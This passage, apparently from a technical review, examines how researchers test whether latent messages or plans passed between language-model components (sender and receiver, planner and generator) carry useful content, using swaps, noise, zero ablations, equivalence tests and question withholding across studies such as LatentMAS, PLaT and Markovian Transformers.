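Removing the message also gives the actor an unfamiliar input. Du and colleagues separately trained models to do the tasks without any plan. On unseen tasks, the LLaMA version scored 70.3%, while the actor scored 70.9% with the right message and 58.4% without one. The removal test makes the message look worth 12.5 points, but the actor with the right message scored only 0.6 points higher than the model that never learned to expect one.

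Interlat comes closest to measuring a curve when it shortens the messages. On seen tasks, the larger Qwen actor scored 62.1% with none of the message, 67.9% with a tenth of it, 72.1% with half and 70.5% with all of it. The scores in between go up and down, and the reported margins are one to three points, so small differences may be chance. The first tenth of the message gave most of the benefit, which an all-or-nothing test could not have shown.

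The last variant changes the sender instead of corrupting the messages. Du and colleagues trained a LLaMA actor on messages from a Qwen sender, and it did about as well as with messages from a LLaMA sender (71.0% on seen tasks and 71.4% on unseen ones). The information in the messages can therefore pass between model families, at least after training.

### The advice to use realistic replacements

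Researchers who study single language models have faced the same choice in activation patching, the copying of internal vectors from one run of a model into another. To find out which vectors matter, they need a run in which the model has lost some information. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of producing such a run. One adds strong noise to the vectors for the key words, and the other replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

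In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in importance for factual recall around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping words.

Zhang and Nanda then looked inside GPT-2 small for the reason. They used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where certain parts of the model find the missing name and copy it. These parts normally put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", the attention shifted in the usual pattern to "John", now the correct name. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the attention was split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

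Restoring the earlier components that guide this choice brought performance back completely after a swap, but only about halfway after noise. The noise had removed the information and also disrupted the parts of the model that use it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. They recommend using noise only when there is no suitable word swap.

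Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer vectors from a related prompt to zeros, averages or noise, mainly because they give more control over what changes. Replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question. For the apple problem, the equivalent would be a plan for three boxes of five apples, which changes only one quantity, whereas noise removes the quantities, operations, topic and language.

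### When a realistic replacement still misleads

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even vectors built from real ones can be off-distribution. In its geometric example, combining the horizontal position of one point on a circle with the vertical position of another can give a point outside the circle, up to √2 times as far from the centre. Similarly, combining half the entries of one length-1 plan vector with the remaining entries of another can give a vector of any length from 0 to √2.

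Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods of intervention. Some departures are harmless because they don't affect the rest of the network. Others activate what the researchers call hidden pathways, parts of the network that natural inputs never activate.

In one worked example, a tiny network assigns an input to class A if its score is above zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input raises its score from 0 to 0.5, so the network assigns it to class A, as expected. But the whole increase comes from a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class, so the result reveals nothing about how the network normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far their replacements depart from normal vectors and to test them in varied contexts, but they had no general way to tell which departures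 are harmful.

Measuring the distance from normal vectors is not enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026, not the Liu and Chen behind JEPA-Reasoner) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers knew exactly which successful interventions depended on them. They then checked whether those interventions produced vectors unusually far from normal ones.

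Each distance measure's score was how often it ranked an intervention that succeeded through a planted pathway as more unusual than one that succeeded genuinely, where 0.5 is chance. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest normal vector scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the interventions that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal than the genuine ones. A replacement plan could likewise resemble a real one and still make the generator work abnormally.

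A better check is to measure effects later in the network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* introduces a test that forces later units back into the range they occupy in normal runs and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test's score was 0.82 or higher when the planted pathways pushed individual units out of their normal range. On the three larger models, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every unit stayed within its normal range and only their combination was abnormal.

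These pathways were artificial, and natural ones may be rare. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. But in one grammar task with Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% when the researchers kept their search method from using the part of the vector that normally carries the answer.

The same kind of check could help with a Talker. If noise pushed its internal units far outside their normal range, any gibberish it produced would be poor evidence about how it normally works. If a replacement kept the units within range and the text still failed, missing information would be a more plausible cause, though the check can miss abnormal combinations of values that are each within range.

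## Replacing the plan with one made for another input

A swap gives the generator a real plan that the same planner made for a different input. The plan's length, statistics and internal order are normal, and only its content is wrong for the question. Noise and zeros are poor replacements mainly because they don't resemble plans. The Sartre plan in the Talker test and the message from another task in Interlat were both swaps.

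Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, shuffle the messages within a batch of questions so that no question keeps its own. Both conditions then use the same set of messages, so any difference in accuracy must come from which message goes with which question, not from unusual vectors in one condition.

The reverse replacement has the right content in the wrong form. In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built small Interlat systems and then changed the sending model without retraining the connection to the receiver. One receiver solved 12.0% of a set of competition maths problems with its original sender, 0.7% with the new sender, and 0.5% with no message. A receiver can therefore gain almost nothing from messages about the right problem if their form is wrong, so a replacement with the wrong content needs to keep the right form.

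### Splitting the gain in two

Suppose researchers run a system three times on the same questions. The generator gets the right plans, then plans made for other inputs, then no plans. Call the three accuracies A(right), A(other) and A(none). The total effect of supplying the right plan is A(right) − A(none). Subtracting A(other) and adding it back gives

A(right) − A(none) = [A(other) − A(none)] + [A(right) − A(other)]

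The presence effect, A(other) − A(none), is the change from supplying any realistic plan, even one for the wrong input. The content effect, A(right) − A(other), is the change from replacing another input's plan with the right one.

RoT, the visual reasoner that Wei and colleagues tested, did almost as well with another problem's vectors as with the right ones. Of the 42 points that the vectors added to its score, 41 came from their presence and 1 from their content. Someone who only deleted the vectors would have attributed all 42 points to the reasoning in them.

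The identity holds for any three numbers, so it doesn't show that a system contains two separate mechanisms. The other input's plan also may not be neutral. If the generator follows it to a wrong answer, A(other) falls, which makes the content effect larger and the presence effect smaller or even negative. A large content effect can therefore mean that the right plan helps, that the wrong one hurts, or both.

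### Zhang and Emu's audit

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applied this split to LatentMAS, in which copies of one language model work in sequence. The sender passes on its key-value cache, the vectors that a transformer stores for each position it has processed so that later positions can use them. The receiver generates the answer starting from this cache. Unlike a Talker, the receiver is a complete language model and can work on the question itself.

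Zhang and Emu tested each question with its own message, with no message, and with each of four messages of similar length from other questions in the same test set. They averaged the scores for those four messages. GSM8K is the set of grade-school maths problems from earlier, MATH-500 contains competition problems, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions. Effects are in percentage points.

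| Benchmark | Model | Questions | Total effect | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

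On GSM8K, a message about another question lowered the smaller model's score by about six points, and having the right content recovered about five of them. Because these effects nearly cancel, the total alone suggests that the message hardly mattered. On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points, but more than half of that gain also appeared with messages about the wrong problem. A developer who saw only the 15-point gain might have attributed all of it to the sender's reasoning.

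### Sending information and using it

The content effect is one of Zhang and Emu's five measures, under the name content-attributable gain. The other four are:

- Positive signalling is whether the message encodes something about the sender, in this case whether the sender's own answer was correct.
- Positive listening is how far the receiver's predicted probabilities move when it gets the right message instead of none.
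- Causal influence of communication is how far they move when it gets the right message instead of another question's.
- The self-substitution gap is the accuracy with the sender's message minus the accuracy with a message that the receiver generated for itself, from the same question and with the same amount of computation.

Positive listening measures any change in the predictions, helpful or not, between giving the right message and giving none. Both the message's presence and its content contribute to that change, so positive listening differs from the presence effect. On MATH-500, accuracy rose even in runs where the probabilities for the first token barely changed. On the other two benchmarks, some large changes in those probabilities came with no gain in accuracy.

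The distinction between signalling and listening comes from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019). They trained pairs of small neural networks to play games in which each player picks an action and a table, changed at random every round, gives the rewards. The players could exchange a symbol before acting. One player's symbols came to predict its next action, so it was signalling, but in 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other player's choice.

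Lowe and colleagues then trained players with every symbol replaced by a random one before it reached the other player. The symbols players sent still predicted their own actions about as well as in normal training (0.198 on the paper's measure, against 0.202). Each player computed its action and its symbol from shared layers, so the two were correlated whether or not anyone used the symbol. With separate networks, the score fell to 0.028. The symbols were also redundant, since the reward table alone predicted the other player's action about as well.

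A decoupled model would show signalling without listening if its plan encoded 10 but its generator got 10 from the prompt without using the plan.

Giving the receiver a message it generated itself tests whether useful content has to come from a separate agent. For the smaller model on GSM8K, the receiver scored 5.17 points higher with the sender's message for the same question than with messages for other questions. It scored 2.00 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, though this difference could be due to chance. The sender's content was useful, but the receiver could apparently have supplied it.

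The larger model's result on MATH-500 was stranger. With the sender's message, it scored 10.00 points higher than with either the receiver's own message or no message. So the receiver's own message about the right problem added nothing, while the sender's messages about wrong problems added eight points. But ten points on 40 problems is only four answers, so the result should be replicated before anyone tries to explain it.

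### What 40 or 100 questions can show

Several effects in Zhang and Emu's table equal very few answers. The larger model's content effect on GSM8K, −2.29 points, equals fewer than three answers out of 120 (60 questions, each run twice). Its content effect on MATH-500, +1.88 points, equals less than one answer out of 40.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a proportion p of correct answers to n questions, it is

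SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 75% on 60 questions has a standard error of about 5.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 11 points either way. For the difference between two such scores from separate sets of questions, the interval is more than 15 points either way, so a content effect of 5 points would be too small to detect.

Swaps allow a more precise comparison, because the same questions appear in both conditions. Researchers can take the difference question by question, so that a problem that is hard with any plan adds nothing to it. Miller's formula for the variance of such a paired difference subtracts twice the covariance of the two sets of scores:

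Var(paired difference) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

If the scores in the example have a correlation of 0.5, pairing narrows the interval from more than 15 points either way to about 11. Running each question several times also helps, but only by averaging out the model's random choices. The smaller model's GSM8K result comes from 300 runs, but these are three runs on each of 100 problems, so they don't count as 300 independent questions.

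Zhang and Emu do pair their comparisons. For the smaller model on GSM8K, the intervals for presence and content both exclude zero, so the evidence for the hidden cancellation is fairly convincing. On MATH-500, the interval for the same model's content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

The interval for the larger model's content effect on MATH-500 crosses zero, but this does not show that content had no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that the same outcome can arise because there is no real difference or because the data are too few or too variable to reveal one.

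Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test. Researchers first set upper and lower bounds between which an effect would be too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases these bounds on the smallest effect of interest. Researchers then test whether the data rule out effects outside the bounds. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside them.

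Zhang and Emu set their bounds at ±1 point. None of the content effects or self-substitution gaps they plot for GSM8K and MATH-500 met those bounds, which was almost inevitable because one answer on the smallest test is worth 2.5 points.

### A larger audit of the same system

Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS on 500 questions per benchmark and ran each condition five times. They set their equivalence bounds at ±2.8 points because its developers report an average gain of 2.8% over a version that communicates in text. A content effect smaller than that can't account for the gain.

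They also measured accuracy without a message for the five combinations below, which include MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The following split uses their averages.

| Benchmark | Model | No message | Another question's | The right one | Total = presence + content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 92.36 | 89.24 | 90.76 | −1.60 = −3.12 + 1.52 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-4B | 95.64 | 88.08 | 88.28 | −7.36 = −7.56 + 0.20 |
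| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 93.04 | 93.68 | 93.68 | +0.64 = +0.64 + 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 96.64 | 96.96 | 96.60 | −0.04 = +0.32 − 0.36 |
| MedQA | Qwen3-8B | 64.20 | 74.80 | 75.20 | +11.00 = +10.60 + 0.40 |

All five content effects passed the equivalence test, as did two more from a 14-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model on GSM8K, the presence effect is harmful and the content effect is helpful, as Zhang and Emu found, but both are much smaller than theirs. For the larger model, the negative content effect they found has disappeared, so it was probably due to chance. The questions and settings differed between the audits, but the results from the larger samples deserve more weight.

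Cheng and colleagues calculated these intervals from the variation between the five runs, with the questions fixed, so the intervals don't account for chance in which questions were chosen. When the researchers reran the analysis with the questions resampled, the content effects for the Qwen models still stayed within the bounds.

Mistral-Nemo-12B, a model from another family, had a content effect of −1.12 points on GSM8K, with an interval that crosses zero and lies inside the equivalence bounds. But the result narrowly failed the equivalence test after correction for multiple tests, so Cheng and colleagues report that they detected no advantage but don't claim to have shown there is none.

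MedQA helps explain how a message about the wrong question can be useful. Without a message, 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers were in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, and these counted as wrong. With the right message, only 34 were. Much of the 10.6-point presence effect may therefore come from the receiver learning how to lay out its answer, which a message about any medical question could teach it. (Replacing the message with zeros lowered accuracy to 60.5%, below the score with no message, so a test with zeros alone would have made the message look worth 14.7 points instead of 11.)

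### When the receiver needs the message

A content effect near zero could mean that the receiver can answer without the message or that it can't read the message. To find out which, Cheng and colleagues gave the sender facts that the receiver could get only from the message. For each question, only the sender was given four statements pairing made-up names with made-up signal words. The receiver had to pick which of the four names matched a given word.

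Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it was given each question's own message. When it was given another question's message, it got about 11% right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. About 64% of its answers matched the correct letter for that other question, so the model could clearly read the messages and was following the wrong ones.

Cheng and colleagues also tried a milder replacement, a message the sender produced by processing the right question with statements that didn't contain the answer. Accuracy was then about 24%, about 76 points lower than with the right message. Using another question's message instead lowered accuracy by 89 points. The extra 13-point drop occurs because that message is misleading.

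Even a content effect this large doesn't show which model found the answer. The cache includes vectors for the sender's whole prompt, so the receiver could have looked up the name in the stored statements, much as it would in ordinary text. When Cheng and colleagues discarded those vectors and passed on only the newest latent ones, accuracy fell to about 3.5%, whether the message was right or wrong. This is consistent with the receiver doing its own lookup, but about four-fifths of the answers were also unreadable, so the drop may have another cause.

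Even when a task requires the message, its content may not get through. In KVComm, which passes on only some of the sender's layers, the content effect on this task was 7 to 11 points. Cheng and colleagues detected no content effect in C2C, which translates one model's cache for a different model. C2C's receiver scored about 23% whether the message was right or wrong, but only 6% with zeros, so comparing the right message only with zeros would have suggested that content was getting through.

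### Hidden Messages

In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) used swaps on diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. Each message is a sender's internal state compressed into four vectors of 128 numbers each, which the receiver uses while revising its own answer. The researchers left the language models unchanged and trained only the parts that write and read the messages.

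The experiments used three tasks. In the first, a small model called Tiny-A2D had to follow a chain of two to four facts split between two agents. The second, the slot task, used the larger Dream-7B. One agent knew which of ten slots to look up, and the other had the table of codes. The first agent had to send the slot, receive the code and give it as the answer. The third task used QASC, a set of science questions with eight options whose answers each depend on two facts. Each agent had the question, the options and one of the facts.

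| Task | No message | Another example's | The right one | Total = presence + content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6 | 9.3 | 72.9 | +64.3 = +0.7 + 63.6 |
| Slot and code | 9.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | +90.2 = −9.8 + 100.0 |
| QASC | 72.6 | 46.8 | 80.8 | +8.2 = −25.8 + 34.0 |

(Gazzaev and colleagues use "presence" for the difference between the right message and none, which is the total effect here.)

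They also made targeted substitutions, which are more precise than swaps because they change a single fact. In the chain task, they altered one of the sender's facts without changing the receiver's own information. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of examples and gave the new correct answer in 72.9%. In the slot task, when they changed a code in the table, the receiver switched to the new code every time. These results are hard to explain unless the messages contain the relevant facts.

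The two tasks probably divide the work differently, though. In the chain task, neither agent has the whole chain, so the receiver probably has to combine the message with its own facts. In the slot task, the agent with the table seems to look up the code, and the receiver seems to read it out. When Gazzaev and colleagues allowed only one exchange, just before the answer, the agent with the table had to send its message before learning which slot mattered, and accuracy was 10.8%. If the message had carried the whole table, the receiver could have found the code itself.

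Swaps and substitutions gave similar results in both tasks, with large content effects and answers that followed the altered fact. Only the timing test distinguished the two tasks. Substituting a fact in the sender's input can't distinguish them, because the sender processes the new fact before it writes the message. The receiver gives the new answer whether the message contains that answer or only the fact needed to work it out.

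### Misled on questions it could answer

The receiver in the QASC task got 72.6% of the questions right without a message, when guessing would give 12.5%. Compared with that no-message score, the right message raised accuracy to 80.8%, a gain of 8.2 points with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 10.7, and another question's message lowered it to 46.8%.

Of the 1,000 questions, the receiver answered 726 correctly alone and 468 with a wrong message. At least 258 questions therefore went from right to wrong, more than a third of those it could answer alone. The receiver still had the question, the options and its own fact, but the wrong message overrode them.

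Part of the reason is that Gazzaev and colleagues trained the QASC messages to encode the label of the correct option. When they swapped messages, they chose ones from questions with a different correct label. A wrong message therefore probably indicated a particular wrong option, and the receiver had learned to rely on the label in the message. A message that encoded only the sender's fact might have done less harm, because the receiver could easily disregard a fact about volcanoes when answering a question about frogs.

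The content effect is 34.0 points (interval 30.7 to 37.2), but quoting it as the value of the message would be misleading, because about 26 of those points are damage from the wrong message and only 8 are benefit from the right one. Gazzaev and colleagues rightly point out that extra computation or a fixed prompt couldn't produce this pattern, since neither depends on which question the message came from. Their result is strong evidence that the receiver uses the content.

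The accuracy a receiver loses in a swap can also be a misleading guide to what it can do alone. This receiver could answer nearly three-quarters of the questions without the sender, but a test that compared only right and wrong messages would have found a 34-point drop, which might have suggested that it couldn't answer alone. It still got 46.8% right with the wrong message, so its own reasoning seems to have prevailed in many cases. Gazzaev and colleagues don't report how often it chose the option that the wrong message encoded, which would have shown how much of its behaviour was readout.

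### Swapping plans for a generator trained to reconstruct text

The receivers in these studies are complete language models that could already answer questions before they received any messages. Liu and Chen trained the Talker only to reconstruct text from plans, so it has never had to answer a question without one. This difference changes what each part of the decomposition can show.

Having no message is an ordinary situation for a LatentMAS receiver, so A(none) measures what it can do alone. The Mono-Talker's only input is the plan, so researchers would have to replace it with zeros or noise to test the Talker without one. The presence effect would then largely measure the Talker's reaction to an unfamiliar input. The content effect doesn't have this problem because both of its conditions use real plans.

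But the content effect would almost certainly be large whether or not the Mono-Talker reasons. Suppose that instead of the apple plan, it receives a plan for five bags of six pears with one pear eaten. Because it doesn't have the apple question, it would write 29. It would do so if the plan contained that answer, and also if the plan contained only 5, 6 and 1 and it did the arithmetic itself. Either way, the answer to the apple question would be wrong and the content effect would be the same.

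Swapping plans could reveal more if the generator also receives the question. Given the apple question and the pear plan, an answer of 29 would follow the plan and an answer of 10 would follow the question. An answer of 11 would be the most interesting, because it combines two numbers from the question with one from the plan (3 × 4 − 1). The planner never computed 11 for either problem, so if such answers kept appearing, the generator would have to be doing the arithmetic. To find them, researchers would need to record the wrong answers themselves, as Cheng and colleagues did when they counted answers that matched the other question's.

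## Keeping the question from the generator

Researchers can build the system so that the generator receives the plan but never the question. Anything specific to the question that the generator gets right must then have come through the plan. Tests that use noise, zeros or swaps change the plan instead, and the generator may still have other information to work with. Here the generator also trains without the question, so the question's absence isn't an unfamiliar input, as a missing plan would be.

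In the notation used for JEPA-Reasoner, withholding the question Q from the generator reduces P(X | R, Q) to P(X | R). The generator then can't ignore the plan and get the 10 in the apple problem from the prompt, but it could still receive 3, 4 and 2 in the plan and do the arithmetic itself.

### Finding a route through a tree

Liu and Chen used this design in their tree-search experiment. Each problem is a randomly generated binary tree of depth up to 4, with a letter for every node. The system must give the route from the root to a target leaf. In the paper's example, the input lists the parent-child pairs NL, NO, LJ, LI, OA, OM, JB, JH, IG, IF, AD, AE, MK and MC, then gives N as the root and K as the target. The correct route is N, O, M, K.

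Finding it takes several lookups. K is a child only in the pair MK, M only in OM, and O only in NO. Working down from the root is harder, because this tree has eight leaves and choosing branches at random would lead to K one time in eight.

The Reasoner received the whole problem, but the Mono-Talker received only the vectors that describe the route. Together they produced exactly the right route 99.87% of the time. Liu and Chen write that the restriction "guaranteed the Talker could not solve the task on its own", and they conclude that only the Reasoner did the reasoning.

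This is much better evidence than their five outputs about Bacon and Sartre. A generator can reason from the prompt, its stored knowledge or the plan, and the experiment removes the first two. The Talker had no list of pairs to search, and it couldn't have memorised that M's parent is O because the letters were assigned at random and M's parent differs from tree to tree.

That leaves the plan, which probably names the nodes almost directly, because the Reasoner's training rewarded it for making each vector resemble the one for the next letter on the route. The vectors turned out to be blends of the right node and its sibling, with the right node nearly always the stronger. The Talker may therefore have had to choose between L and O, but it could hardly have done so by reasoning, because it had no information about whose child M is and so couldn't use the fact that M comes next.

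"Guaranteed" is still a little too strong. The Reasoner had access to the whole tree when it computed each route vector, so information about other branches could have entered those vectors. Liu and Chen don't report checking for this. Their training method makes it unlikely, but the restriction alone doesn't prevent it.

The larger limitation is that the task leaves the generator little to do. The answer is a few letters, the problem already gives the first and last, and each vector stands for one letter. Once the planner has found the route, the Talker has no reasoning left to do. If each node had a number and the task were to add up the numbers along the route, the plan could contain the total, or it could contain only the numbers and leave the Talker to add them. A perfect score wouldn't distinguish the two. GSM8K problems are more like this version, so the tree search shows that a planner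 can do all the reasoning in a decoupled model, but not that it does so in the maths experiments.

### Giving PLaT's Decoder more information

PLaT applies a similar restriction to maths word problems. Its Decoder receives only the current vector and the part of the current segment it has already written. Wang and colleagues also trained two versions with less restricted Decoders. One also receives the earlier vectors, and the other receives both the earlier vectors and the question.

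The table gives Pass@1, the percentage of questions for which the first sampled answer is correct, for versions built on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. GSM-Hard uses larger numbers than GSM8K, SVAMP varies the wording of simple problems, and MultiArith problems require several operations each.

| Benchmark | Current vector only | With earlier vectors | With earlier vectors and question |
|---|---|---|---|
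| GSM8K | 36.20 | 38.51 | 31.61 |
| GSM-Hard | 8.26 | 8.53 | 7.05 |
| SVAMP | 43.00 | 45.65 | 33.60 |
| MultiArith | 84.63 | 93.06 | 60.93 |

The version of the Decoder that received the question had the lowest score on all four benchmarks. Compared with the version that received only the earlier vectors, it scored about 7 points lower on GSM8K and 32 lower on MultiArith. These results suggest that lacking the question was not why the Decoder struggled.

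Wang and colleagues don't explain the drop. The Decoder may have had little to gain from seeing the question, because the Planner has it available at every step and each vector can already include whatever the Decoder needs from it. This would explain why the score didn't rise, but not why it fell.

Joint training may explain the fall. When the Decoder can take the numbers from the question, training puts less pressure on the Planner to include them in its vectors. The Decoder may then learn to solve part of the problem itself, less reliably than the Planner would have. The scores for repeated attempts fit this explanation. On GSM8K, at least one of 128 sampled answers was right for 80.29% of questions with the extra information and 80.59% without it. The extra information barely changed how many questions the model could get right in 128 attempts, but it made each attempt less likely to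 be right.

The benefit of the earlier vectors could also be an accident of training. The published margins come from sampling the same trained model several times, not from training it again, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs. The scores are also sensitive to other design choices. Using two vectors per segment instead of one, without any earlier vectors, raised the MultiArith score from 84.63% to 93.61%. The earlier vectors may therefore help simply because they give the generator more numbers to read.

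These scores don't show what a particular Decoder relies on, because each column of the table describes a different Planner as well as a different Decoder. The Planner in the first column had to learn to supply a Decoder that received no other input, while the Planner in the last column did not. A low score in the last column could mean that the Decoder used the question a great deal but badly, or that it hardly used the question at all.

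Researchers could take the trained version that receives the question, change the question but keep the plan, and see which of the two the answer follows. They could also freeze a single Planner and train several Decoders on its vectors, so that only the Decoder differed. Adding the question to the original Decoder without retraining would be less useful, since that Decoder has never received one.

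Even a Decoder that only reads out its vector may not accurately describe how PLaT reached an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against treating fluent readouts as verified explanations. The Planner never receives the Decoder's text, so if the Decoder writes "3 × 4 = 12" from one vector and "10" from a later one, the 10 didn't come from the written 12.

### Answering from written reasoning alone

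In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to read a question, write some reasoning, and then answer from that reasoning alone, with the question removed. They call the model Markovian because its answer depends only on the current state, which is the reasoning.

Here the reasoning serves as the plan, but it consists of words instead of vectors, and one network both writes it and answers from it. Training rewards the model when its reasoning makes the correct answer more probable than the untrained model's reasoning does. The reasoning also has a maximum length (100 tokens for GSM8K).

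Viteri and colleagues trained a comparison model the same way, except that it could still read the question when it answered. The table gives accuracy in percent for models based on Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and each arithmetic problem is a sum of fifteen numbers between 1 and 99.

| Task | Before training | Reasoning only | Reasoning and question |
|---|---|---|---|
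| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Arithmetic | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |

Hiding the question lowered scores only slightly on three of the five tasks, but by about 13 points on MMLU. The 6-point difference on GSM8K may be partly due to the training recipe, because a model trained with a simpler recipe scored 62.2% on that task with the question still hidden.

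The arithmetic problems show most clearly what the model learned. Before training, its reasoning might list the numbers and give 2,314 as their sum, which is impossible for fifteen numbers no larger than 99. After training, it wrote a running total, such as "6 + 89 = 95" and then "95 + 38 = 133". At the end of the list, the model only has to copy the last total, so here the written reasoning contains the conclusion and the answer is a readout of it.

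Viteri and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the reasoning by damaging between 20% and 100% of it. They deleted random tokens, replaced random characters, replaced digits, or cut text from the beginning or the end. Averaged over all types and amounts of damage, the model without the question lost 25.0 more points of accuracy than the comparison model on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU.

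Viteri and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning matters more to a model trained without the question. It probably does, but the comparison model has a large advantage because it can still try to answer the question when all its reasoning is deleted, while the other model has nothing left to use. The extra loss on ARC-Challenge partly measures what the comparison model can do with the question alone.

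The small differences between the models are more surprising. On arithmetic, the model without the question lost 1.5 points less than the one that could read it. Replacing 20% of the characters made each model lose about half of its correct answers. The comparison model could read all fifteen numbers, yet it depended on its written totals about as much as the model that had nothing else. A generator that can read the question may therefore make little use of it, so withholding the question is a stricter condition than some systems need.

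Viteri and colleagues also tested whether other models could use Llama's reasoning. As Llama trained on GSM8K, its reasoning increasingly helped Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and even GPT-2, a much weaker model, predict the answer. They argue that GPT-2 couldn't decode a sophisticated hidden message, so the reasoning must be in ordinary language.

This is good evidence against a private code, but a trace that openly states "the answer is 10" would help GPT-2 just as much. That makes a weak reader useful for checking whether the planner or the generator solved the problem. If a reader too weak to solve the problem can still get the answer from the trace, the trace probably contains the answer. Researchers could test this directly by measuring how often such a reader answers correctly, whereas the published comparison measures only how probable the answer becomes.

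In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind PLaT, warn that forcing a model to answer from its reasoning alone may produce traces that simply reveal the answer. Viteri and colleagues accept that their model could work out an answer while reading the question and then write reasoning to fit it. They think this is unlikely because they limit the reasoning's length and penalize departures from the original model's style. But they claim only that the reasoning is enough to produce the answer, not that it shows how the model found it.

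### Blocking the question without deleting it

CASE takes a less drastic approach. It trains a single model partly on examples with the question left blank, so that the model learns to answer from the reasoning. Other training examples pair the same question with different reasoning and a different answer, or add a misleading hint to the question while keeping the correct reasoning. When the model answers, CASE leaves the question in place but blocks attention to it. Attention is the mechanism that lets one position in a transformer take in information from another, so the answer can draw on the reasoning but not directly on the question.

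Wang, Yao and colleagues report that blocking attention to the question gives better accuracy and faithfulness than deleting it. They explain that the model processed its reasoning while it had access to the question. But this means the vectors behind the words may contain information from the question that the words do not. Blocking attention preserves that information, whereas deleting the question and processing the words again would remove it. Some of the extra accuracy may therefore come from the question.

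One of their tests could help measure this. It keeps the reasoning fixed, replaces the question and checks whether the answer changes. If direct attention to the question is blocked, a change could come only from the vectors that represent the reasoning, since its words are the same. This test is the reverse of a plan swap, and it would suit any decoupled model whose generator receives the question.

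Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, hide the question only during training updates, so their model can still read everything when it answers. They trained it on arithmetic problems with a hint attached, supposedly a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. They then changed the hint's value either in the question or in the written reasoning, and measured which change affected the answer more. Under ordinary training, the question increasingly had more influence than the reasoning. With the question hidden during updates, the reasoning continued to have about as much influence as the question, or more.

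So training a model without the question can make it rely more on its reasoning, even when it later sees the question. But if the question and the reasoning have equal influence, the question still directly affects the answer a good deal. A developer who wants to exclude the question completely also has to withhold it when the model answers.

### The question can travel inside the plan

Withholding the question from the generator, even completely, blocks only the direct route. The planner must still receive the question, and nothing in the design prevents it from passing the question on.

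In PLaT, the first vector is the Planner's hidden state at the end of the question, transformed by a small additional network. The Planner may already have done some arithmetic by then, but the vector may also be little more than an encoding of the question. Such an encoding would easily fit. A 60-token question needs about 900 bits, at about 15 bits per token, while a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold at most 32,768. The margin is similar in the tree search, where fifteen letters take about 70 bits and a single vector has 384 numbers.

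The same thing can happen when the plan is written in words. The style penalty that Viteri and colleagues use discourages secret codes, but not restating the problem before solving it, which is ordinary English. A person can at least read the trace and notice the restatement, which isn't possible with a plan made of vectors.

Tests of reasoning traces may also miss a trace that merely copies the question. Jia and colleagues require a faithful trace to be sufficient (it leaves little uncertainty about the answer), complete (the question adds nothing to it) and necessary (changing it changes the answer). When the answer comes from the trace alone, a copy of the question can meet all three requirements if the model reading the trace can solve the problem. That model would then be doing all the reasoning.

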